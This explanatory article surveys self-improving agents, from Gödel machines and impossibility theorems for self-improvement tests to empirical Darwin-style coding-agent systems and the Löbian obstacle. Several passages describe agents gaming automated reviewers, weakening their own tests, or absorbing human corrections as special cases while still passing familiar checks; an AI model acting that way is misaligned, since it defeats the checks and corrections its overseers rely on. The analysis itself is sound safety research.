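The designer supplies the axioms for these proofs. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what code the machine starts with, how the environment may respond, and how much reward or cost each event brings. In the standard version, utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and it takes into account the cost of searching for proofs. The machine then works as follows:

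1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each has a starting probability that determines its share of the time, so a program with a probability of 1/1,000 gets about a thousandth of it.
2. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what is in the machine's memory. This keeps invalid steps out of the proof.
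3. Along with the proof, the program writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the searcher.
4. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. If that line is a *target theorem* about the candidate, the machine runs the rewrite.

The target theorem has this form, where t is a time slightly in the future:

utility if the machine switches at t > utility if it does not switch at t

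The theorem includes a time t because checking takes time, and a rewrite worth making now may not be worth making later. If the machine can't finish its checks before t, it doesn't switch.

If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on running its present code, which will keep searching and may find a different rewrite. The target theorem therefore compares modifying now with thinking longer. Suppose a chess-playing machine would score 60 if it never changed, and it has found a rewrite worth 70. This isn't enough to justify switching. If another hour of search has a 50% chance of finding a rewrite worth 90, and the delay costs 5, then searching on is worth

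0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 − 5 = 75

The target theorem is false, so the machine should keep searching. If the delay reduced the value of continuing to search by 15, that value would be 65, and the theorem would be true. Russell and Wefald's program made a similar comparison for each step of its search, but it could use an estimate. A Gödel machine has to prove which option has the higher value, although it needn't calculate either value exactly.

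### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that these rewrites are *globally optimal*. If the utility function can be stated formally and the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, switching is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the value of not switching already includes every rewrite the search might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the machine could not have proved that it should switch now.

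This optimality is narrower than the name suggests. The machine compares the rewrite with what its own searcher would go on to find, and a better searcher might find something much better. The theorem also requires more than consistent axioms, because consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms include the false claim that no opponent ever plays the French Defence, the machine may correctly derive a target theorem for a rewrite that loses to that opening.

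A proof of higher utility also doesn't show that the machine can solve problems that were previously beyond it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that if everything the machine uses is computable from some fixed set of resources, one program with those resources can simulate the machine through all its rewrites. The machine may get faster or make better choices, but it can't decide a question that no program with those resources could decide.

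### Why the proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems are easy to prove. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that takes very little time to make and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. In another, the machine earns the most by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its first program begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

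But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. A machine with limited resources must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. They consider a programming agent built on a language model. Whether a tool for running tests would help this agent depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse it in another. To prove that the tool helps, the agent would need axioms from which the model's behaviour follows in useful detail, and nobody has such axioms.

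In 2006, Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical Gödel machine existed yet, and that building one would probably require carefully choosing the axioms and the first proof searcher. The Löbian obstacle adds a difficulty when the rewritten machine will itself act on proofs.

### A program that is good only if rejected

An agent could use an automatic test instead of a proof. An ideal test would always finish, accept every improvement and accept nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such test exists, even for a very simple measure of quality.

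In their model, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the present program, p, output 0, so that its score is 0. Someone proposes replacing it with a program q that does the following:

1. Run the test on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the test accepts q, output 0.
3. If the test rejects q, output 1.

If the test accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p. If the test rejects q, q scores 1 and the test has rejected an improvement. The test is wrong either way. To run the test on itself, q needs access to its own code, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist.

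The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a specific program that defeats a given test, using a method available to anyone who can predict the test's verdict. They see this as a formal version of what happens in practice when a system learns what an automated reviewer accepts and writes its proposals to match.

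The problem remains if the agent only has to pick one improvement from a list. Suppose it can read the code that generates the list, and must return an improvement whenever there is one. The list can consist of a program q followed by endless copies of p, where q outputs 0 if the agent picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

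Adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test flips coins, always finishes, and gives the right verdict on every proposal with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program could then run the test on every possible sequence of flips, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least half. That program would always finish and be right, which the first result rules out.

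Hiding the test from the proposer makes q harder to construct, but q still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict the test. The theorems don't apply to a test that consults a person, because in this model a person isn't a program that always halts. This leaves open whether a person would do better.

An agent can still guarantee that it never accepts a bad change, by rejecting every change, or that it never misses a good one, by accepting every change. A Gödel machine with true axioms is a more useful compromise. It accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that any test based on proofs must miss infinitely many of them. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every improvement that has one. If that list lacked only finitely many improvements, adding them to the program would make it list every true improvement. No program can do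 that, because it would require recognising every program that runs forever without outputting 1.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Proving that no perfect test exists for all programs doesn't prevent an agent from testing programs for a limited time. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. The agent considers a fixed number of proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It can then run each remaining proposal for T steps and return one that beats the present program, if there is one. This procedure always finishes and is always right about the bounded score. (Moser and colleagues also wrote computer-checkable versions of this result and the two main impossibility theorems.)

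The self-referring program no longer causes trouble. It has to run the agent's procedure to find out whether it was chosen, but that procedure includes running the program itself for T steps. The program can't finish within T steps, so it scores 0.

But the bounded score may differ from what the agent cares about. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and tests each version of itself with a limit of one minute per task. The first version solves all ten tasks but takes two minutes over each. Every rewrite makes one task fast and makes the agent fail another:

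| Rewrites accepted | Solved within a minute (bounded score) | Solved in two minutes | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The test accepts every rewrite because each raises the bounded score by one. But each rewrite also lowers the true score, and by the end the agent can do only half the tasks it could do at the start. With 2k tasks, the same construction raises the bounded score from 0 to k and lowers the true score from 2k to k.

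The agents in the model of Tětek and colleagues got worse because they tolerated slightly bad choices. This agent demands a strict improvement at every step and measures it without error, and nobody is trying to deceive it. If an answer is useless to the agent after a minute, the bounded score is the right one and the agent has lost nothing. But if the agent could have waited longer, the test has given the wrong result five times in a row.

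A test with a three-minute limit would reveal the loss at the first rewrite, when the score drops from 10 to 9. Moser and colleagues suggest testing every change with a short limit and occasionally using a longer one. If this agent ran the long test after every second rewrite, and went back to the earlier version whenever the score had fallen, its score would never fall below 8. We don't yet know how fast the score could drift if the proposer adapted to the schedule of long tests.

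### When a better result stops being evidence

The test in that example covers all ten tasks, but most tests cover only a sample of what an agent will meet. A rewrite can improve the agent's score on the sample without making it better elsewhere. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when such rewrites destroy the guarantee that an agent can learn from examples.

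Their example of the problem is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. The agent can rewrite itself to use higher-degree polynomials, and each increase lets it fit its examples at least as well as before. If it has 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit them perfectly whatever their labels are. It could even fit labels chosen by coin flips, and it would then misclassify about half of all new cases.

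The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in this example, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues treat all the rules that an agent could ever reach by rewriting itself as one set. They prove that the usual guarantee of learning still holds if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some number of examples, fixed in advance, will very probably bring the agent close to the best rule in the set, whatever the source of the examples.

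Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. A version that always applies one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can choose among infinitely many such versions, which together cover every possible rule, can fit any examples by picking the right version.

In this model, the agent makes a change only if it has a formal proof that the change immediately raises its utility. Such a change can still be a mistake, because that utility may measure how well the agent fits the examples it already has. A Gödel machine avoids this particular mistake by proving theorems about expected future reward, but these are much harder to prove.

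Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must belong to a set of rules that is fixed in advance and has a limited VC dimension. Its error rate on separate validation examples must also be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds how far any allowed rule's measured error rate is likely to be from its true one, and τ is the true improvement the agent requires.

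Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, so the margin is 8 points. If the old version has a measured error rate of 30% and the new one 22%, the old version's true rate is probably at least 27% and the new one's at most 25%, an improvement of at least 2 points. If every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least 2 points, an agent that starts at 30% can accept at most ten changes when the best allowed rule has a true error rate of 10%.

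The price is that the agent rejects many small but real improvements. To halve ε, it needs about four times as many validation examples.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a fixed source, which may not be true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The guarantee also covers every possible source, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well from its actual source.

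The two tests also protect the agent only while they still apply. An agent that can rewrite them may gain by weakening them. Wang and colleagues say that the tests must either stay fixed or apply to changes in themselves, and they don't claim to have solved the resulting regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the argument to correction by people. If an agent's capacity far outgrows the number of corrections it receives, it can treat each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. It would still pass familiar tests, so the researchers propose measuring how much a batch of new corrections changes the agent.

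### Trying changes out

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues replaces proof with trials. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and the agent's own code is among the software it can edit. The model itself stays the same. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
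2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at test tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The modified copy attempts test tasks.
4. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The copy doesn't have to score higher than its parent. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both and ended the lineage that led to the best agent. Accepting lower-scoring agents carries little risk because the system can always return to an earlier agent in the archive.

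Over 80 rounds, in about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench (a set of real problems from Python projects) rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned, for example, to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent wrote all the changes. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

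The design assumes that an agent which is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is not always true, so their system chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks but its descendants solve only 20 of 80, while another solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 52 of 80. Together with its descendants, the first agent has 32 successes in 100 attempts and the second has 60. The system will usually choose the second, although its own score is lower. The choice is partly random so that agents with few results are sometimes chosen too.

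Later systems changed other steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's, before it proposes a change. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, use the parent's score and a numerical summary of the proposed edit to predict the value of each change before running it. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task.

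| Method | Language model | Test | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
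| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, 145 unseen tasks | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| Predicting each change's value | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, 145 unseen tasks | 57.4% | 65.2% |

Scores are comparable only between rows with the same model and test. The last two rows are the most careful measurements because Darzi and colleagues used one set of tasks to choose the final agent and another to score it. Separate tasks matter because the top agent among many has usually been a little lucky on the tasks used to choose it. The 1.2-point difference between the methods in these two rows is weak evidence that the newer one is better, since scores varied by about 4 points from run to run.

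A rise on one test doesn't guarantee a rise on another. After the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent had improved on Polyglot, Liu and colleagues tried it on a harder set of software problems. It solved 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the first agent and 26.7% for the Mendel agent. The drop from the first agent's score is small and may be chance, because it comes from a subset of the tasks, but it fits the pattern of a test score rising while performance falls elsewhere. Transfer was better in the original experiments, where the Darwin agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

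In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers wrote the step that tells the agent what kind of change to make, and the agent can't alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit that step. Their system improved about as much as the original on Polyglot, from 8.4% to 26.7%. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept papers rose from 0 to 71%, though it began at 0 partly because the first agent answered in the wrong format. In their main experiments, the agents still couldn't change the tests or the way the system chose parents. This prevents an agent from weakening its own tests, but leaves part of the improvement process outside its control. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

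### Changes that carry a proof

An agent could require a proof of something easier to prove than higher utility, such as that a change leaves old results intact, which is the rule in Amin's demonstration. Amin thinks such proofs have become practical because proof checkers now work on large programs and language models can write proofs along with code. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an earlier self-modifying program, wrote new problem-solving rules in the early 1980s without any comparable check.

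Proofs of this kind need axioms about the programming language but not about opponents, customers or the behaviour of a language model. They don't show whether a change is useful, so an agent could combine them with trials. A chess-playing agent might require a proof that a new search routine never makes an illegal move or runs out of time, then play a few hundred games to see whether it wins more often. If every later change must come with the same proof, these guarantees hold for every later version, but the game results apply only to the version that played them.

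In the example with ten tasks, requiring a proof that the new version still solves everything the old one solved would have stopped the drift. The first rewrite fails a task that its predecessor could solve, so no such proof exists. But the same rule would block a rewrite that lost one task and gained five, so the agent would miss some improvements.

Amin's tower of checkers protects each checker from careless or self-serving changes, but the agent still has to rely on the one at the top. Amin leaves open which kinds of system and checker can't work together. If a new checker reasons exactly as the current one does, an agent that wants to prove the new checker sound faces the Löbian obstacle.

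## Why a consistent agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

A proof checker is sound if every claim it certifies is true. Suppose an agent wants to replace its checker with a faster one that accepts exactly the same proofs. People would readily approve this change, since they already rely on the old checker. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that acts only on proofs can't approve it by the obvious argument. They named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

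### An agent that acts only on proofs

The model consists of an agent, a goal and a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules of inference. T includes some facts about the agent's world and ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to describe programs and proofs. Good(c) is the claim that action c serves the goal, and □P is the claim that T proves P. The agent has one rule, which is to do c only after finding a proof of Good(c) in T.

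*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a version in which the agent takes a default action when it finds no proof. For a chess program whose goal is never to make an illegal move, the default could be to resign.

Now the agent considers building a successor that searches faster but follows the same rule with the same theory. Building the successor is an action too, so the agent needs a proof that it serves the goal. The proof follows the chess player's argument about its successor's moves, with "found" now meaning "proved in T". It has two premises:

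1. For every c, if the successor does c, then either □Good(c) or c is the harmless default.
2. For every c, if □Good(c), then Good(c).

The agent can again support the first by reading code. The second, called the *soundness step*, is the inference from "the successor proved it" to "it is true".

The agent can already draw conclusions from individual proofs, so the general claim that whatever T proves is true seems harmless. If someone shows the agent a proof that a knight move is legal, it can work through the same steps and conclude that the move is legal. But it has to approve its successor before the successor's proofs exist, so it needs the general claim. Because the agent acts only on proofs in T, it needs T to prove that claim.

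### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, by proving something more general. For any theory T with enough arithmetic, and any claim P:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P. Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H and therefore proves H.

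The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P, because arithmetic is enough to check a finished proof.
- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because anyone with a proof of P → Q and a proof of P can join them into a proof of Q.
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first of these facts stated inside T.

It also uses a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves supplies it. Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of the following:

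1. L ↔ (□L → P), from the way we built L
2. □L → □(□L → P), from 1
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from 2
4. □L → □□L
5. □L → □P, from 3 and 4
6. □L → P, from 5 and the assumption □P → P
7. L, from 1 and 6
8. □L, since T has now proved L
9. P, from 6 and 8

Anyone with a proof of L could turn it into a proof of P. By the assumption, P would then be true. So if L is provable, P is true. This conditional is L, so the argument proves L, and P follows.

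Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is the falsehood 0 = 1. The claim "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T is consistent". Therefore, if T proves its own consistency, it proves that 0 = 1.

To take the soundness step, the agent needs T to prove □Good(c) → Good(c) for every action c. By Löb's theorem, T must then prove Good(c) for every c. The chess program would have to prove that every move is legal, including moving a pawn backwards. Fallenstein and Soares point out that, in the version with a default action, the agent would have to prove that the default is the worst policy.

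Anything follows from a contradiction, so if T were inconsistent, it would prove that illegal moves are legal, and a successor that relied on T might play one. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that T is consistent, which it cannot do if T is consistent.

This difficulty is the Löbian obstacle. If T is sound, the successor will never do anything bad, but the agent can't prove this in T. The agent could approve a successor restricted to proofs below some fixed length, since it could in principle go through all of them in advance, but it would then be doing the successor's thinking itself.

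### A chain of weaker successors

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be some standard set of axioms, and let each later theory add trust in the one before it:

- T₁ is T₀ plus "if T₀ proves P, then P", for every claim P.
- T₂ is T₁ plus "if T₁ proves P, then P", for every claim P.
- T₃ and the rest continue in the same way.

An agent that uses T₇ can take the soundness step for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument. Yudkowsky compared the supply of theories to a telomere, the chromosome cap that shortens when a cell divides.

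A designer could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, or combine all the numbered theories into one so that the agent can choose later how long a chain it needs. The agent could choose a trillion, but it has to choose some number for its first successor, and the countdown starts from there. The designer can add further theories on top of the combined one, but every chain of successors built this way still ends after finitely many steps.

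The countdown might never matter in practice, since a million rewrites may be more than any agent needs and T₆ is hardly worse than T₇ for proving things about chess. But it is a strange result for a theory of self-improvement, because each successor should think better than its parent yet has to reason from weaker axioms. The last agent in the chain may also refuse a change that the first one approved, even though the change is no more dangerous than it was.

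### The obstacle for an agent that changes nothing

An agent faces the same obstacle if it leaves its code unchanged, because in Fallenstein and Soares's model that choice requires the same kind of proof as a rewrite.

Suppose the agent reads the rule it follows in its own source code and tries to prove that its actions tomorrow will serve the goal. It can prove that it will act only on proofs in T, the theory it uses, or take the default. To conclude that those actions will be good, it also needs the soundness step for T, which T can't prove if it is consistent. So the agent can't endorse its rule, though it will keep following it.

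In the countdown, an agent that uses T₇ can prove that T₆ is sound, but not that T₇ is. If it needs such a proof before it entrusts tomorrow's decisions to a version of itself, it will oddly prefer a version that uses T₆, which has fewer axioms, to one that still uses T₇. If it repeats this every day, it will be using T₀ after seven days.

The designer could let the agent keep its present code without a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this leads to a different problem. The machine has to compare switching to new code with continuing under its present theory, which it can't prove consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the proof searcher might find a "proof" in favour of any rewrite, including the best one possible. The machine can't rule out that continuing would lead to the best outcome by luck, so it can't prove that switching now is strictly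 better.

This argument does not seem to apply to some target theorems. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the machine already knows the most profitable action. It can prove that nothing it might find later would make up for the delay, whether or not its theory is consistent. But an agent that is still improving can rarely show that a rewrite is the best one possible.

### Endless trust and a false belief

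Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes two partial repairs. One of them, by Herreshoff, numbers the theories upwards so that the supply never runs out. Each theory Tₙ consists of arithmetic plus a conditional form of trust in the next:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

Logicians can encode any proof as a whole number. An agent that uses T₅ checks whether 5 encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. 5 does not, so the agent trusts a successor that uses T₆. That successor checks 6 in the same way and trusts one that uses T₇. If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every check succeeds and the chain never ends.

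But every theory in this series proves that set theory contains a contradiction. Call that claim S, and let P be the statement that every theory in the series proves S. Suppose P is provable. Then each Tₙ can prove S by cases. If n encodes a contradiction, S is true. If it doesn't, whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, and Tₙ₊₁ proves S, so S is true either way. This shows that if P is provable, then P is true (□P → P), and by Löb's theorem P holds without the supposition.

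The false belief explains how the series can avoid contradicting itself. An agent that believes S expects the check to fail at some number N. T_N then adds nothing to arithmetic, T_{N−1} adds trust in T_N, and so on back to the agent's current theory. The agent therefore sees itself in an extremely long but finite countdown, but if set theory is consistent, there is no such N.

This belief could affect what the agent does. If someone asks it for a machine that will eventually ring a bell, it might build one that searches for contradictions in set theory and rings the bell when it finds one.

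Benja Fallenstein later constructed an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements. An agent that uses Tₙ can trust Tₙ₊₁ only on claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "The program never makes an illegal move" qualifies because a record of one illegal move would refute it. S is the claim that a contradiction exists, which no finite search can refute, so the argument for the false belief no longer works. The agent can approve successors without limit, but only for goals that it can express in this form.

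### Safe for k steps

The paper's other repair, also by Fallenstein, uses a single theory for every generation and goes by the name *parametric polymorphism*. It adds to arithmetic a symbol k, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave open, and a rule of partial trust:

if T proves a claim about k, and k is above 0, then the claim is true of k − 1.

The agent now acts only on a proof that its action will keep things safe for k steps. It can approve a successor that follows the same rule:

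1. The step in which the agent builds the successor is safe, as the agent can check directly.
2. The successor will act only on a proof in T that its action keeps things safe for k steps.
3. By the rule of partial trust, if k is above 0, things will then be safe for k − 1 steps.
4. With the present step, that makes k steps. (If k is 0, there is nothing to prove.)

Each successor uses the whole of T, so the theory does not weaken from one to the next. The rule also avoids Löb's theorem, because applying it to 0 = 1 yields only "either T is consistent or k is 0", which a consistent theory can prove.

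The axioms are true whichever number k stands for, so we can see from outside that the agent and its successors will be safe for any finite number of steps, whether ten or a million. However, the agent can't conclude from its successor's proof that they will be safe forever, because it trusts a proof about k only as far as k − 1. If the designer replaced k with a fixed number, the old countdown would return.

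### The procrastination paradox

These restrictions on trust may look like technical nuisances, but an agent that trusted its own proofs completely could fail at very simple tasks. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same code. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is fine. It reasons like this:

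1. Suppose I wait.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed even if I wait again.
3. Whatever I prove is true, so the button will be pressed in either case.
4. Therefore I can wait.

So it waits. At the next step nothing has changed, and the argument is as good as before. The agent never presses the button.

Each version of the agent relies on the next one to press the button or to have a good reason for waiting, so every version's reason for waiting depends on a later version. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* calls this infinite buck-passing.

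An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the argument, because line 3 is the soundness step. It can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the procrastination paradox in set theory, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The repairs do not all pass this test:

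| Theories that the successors use | What happens to the button |
|---|---|
| T₇, T₆ and so on down to T₀ | The agents wait up to seven times, and the one that uses T₀ presses |
| Herreshoff's endless series | Every agent waits, expecting the one that uses T_N to press |
| Fallenstein's endless series | The agent presses at once, because it can't trust a proof that the button will be pressed "eventually" |
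| Parametric polymorphism | The agent presses at once, because it must prove that the button will be pressed within k steps, and k might be 0 |

According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, both of Fallenstein's constructions avoid the obstacle and the paradox, but people are still dissatisfied with them. One possible reason it discusses is that an agent should be able to trust the reasoning it actually uses, which neither construction fully allows.

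The paradox also depends on the agent not caring when the button is pressed. If a press loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, the agent does worse each time it waits, and waiting forever is worth nothing. The discussion of reflective oracles suggests that such discounting would probably allow a proof that the agent acts optimally.

Discounting also lets an agent that uses Fallenstein's endless series aim for high utility as well as safety. With a discount, everything after a distant enough date adds almost nothing to a plan's value. Fallenstein and Soares use this to rewrite "this plan is worth at least as much as the default" as a claim that a finite calculation could refute if it were false. An agent can trust its successor on claims of that kind.

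But not every goal allows discounting. A participant in the reflective oracles discussion asks whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks no finite length of time would be enough can't use this solution.

### Proving that a proof will exist

A more recent proposal changes what the agent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a toy problem in which someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every successor in the chain must also take the chocolate.

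In the obvious solution, a program X is *good* if, in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, all the programs take the chocolate. Define a program called Bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good(Y). If the theory is sound, Bot is good. To accept a copy of itself, though, Bot needs a proof of its own goodness, which requires

for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

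To accept itself, Bot would have to prove that its own theory is sound. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, so that good(Y) is plainly false. The theory would then have to prove that it never proves good(Y), and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, Bot doesn't accept itself.

Payor replaces "good" with a slightly different property. A program X is *good-new* if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y it accepts, □good-new(Y). The new program, Bot-new, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good-new(Y). To accept itself, it must prove

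for every Y, □good-new(Y) → □good-new(Y).

This is trivially true, so Bot-new accepts itself. It no longer has to infer that a statement is true because it is provable, since the definition requires only that a proof exist for each later successor.

The definition of good-new mentions itself, but only inside □, so Gödel's method can construct it. A reader noticed that, by Löb's theorem, all properties satisfying this definition are provably equivalent. This answered the reader's earlier worry that programs using different ones would not trust each other.

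Bot-new also accepts the original Bot and every program Bot would have accepted. It rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that accepts Y on finding a proof that a proof of good-new(Y) exists. To accept that program, Bot-new would have to trust its own theory's claim that a proof exists without having the proof, which it still can't do. Payor calls the method brittle and quite specific to the problem, and notes that a reader of an earlier discussion proposed the same idea 13 years before.

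Bot-new proves that its successors will come with proofs, but not that its tenth successor will take the chocolate. We can conclude from outside that it will if we believe the theory is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, and apply that belief once for each generation. This may satisfy the designer, who had to trust the theory anyway, but it gives the agent no new reason to trust itself.

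The method also suits the chocolate problem because every program in the chain has to do something right away. It would fail for the button. Suppose we called an agent good if it presses the button or defers to a provably good successor. An agent that always waits and defers to a copy of itself would then be good exactly when it is provably good. That makes "this agent is good" a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem, so an agent that never presses the button would count as good.

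Löb's theorem can also give an agent justified trust, but not reliably. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a series of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. An agent should continue if none of its successors will explode, and quit otherwise. Each agent looks for proofs about its options in a fixed order and acts on the first that succeeds.

If every agent examines continuing first, they all continue. This follows from Löb's theorem, because a proof that they all continue would give each agent the proof it needs to continue. But if a later agent examines exploding first, the current agent can't rule out that arithmetic is inconsistent and that the later agent will "prove" that exploding is fine. So the current agent quits, even though the later agent would not actually have exploded. An agent's trust in its successors shouldn't depend on the order in which they examine their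 options.

### Whether this is only about formal logic

Real agents don't act only on proofs. People rely on arithmetic without having proved it sound, and a language model can edit a program without proving anything. The obstacle might therefore be an artefact of modelling agents as if they acted only on proofs.

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach for related reasons. Demski thinks results about agents that use probabilities can be strong enough, with solutions that look much less suspicious. Demski also considers maximizing expected value a better way to understand agents, and objects to trying to prove that every action is safe. Demski would prefer to prove safety properties of the whole system, show that they carry over to its successors under reasonable assumptions, and then check what happens when those assumptions are not exactly true.

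Demski still expects arguments like Löb's to matter when agents cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each copy can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the statement that both copies cooperate. They can prove □C → C from their rule, so by Löb's theorem they can prove C, and they cooperate.

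*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes another route to cooperation. It uses a result that Andrew Critch named Payor's lemma: if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The proof is shorter than Löb's and uses no self-referential sentence. T proves P → (□P → P), and therefore □P → □(□P → P). Combined with the assumption, this gives □P → P. So T proves □(□P → P), and P follows by the assumption again. Demski hopes this lemma can replace Löb's theorem in work on cooperation.

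In comments published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, MIRI rejected the claim that its research was about theorem-provers, replying that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think an agent would naturally use it to reason about source code when it needs very high confidence. Such use looks more realistic now than it did in 2014, if Amin is right that language models can supply proofs along with code.

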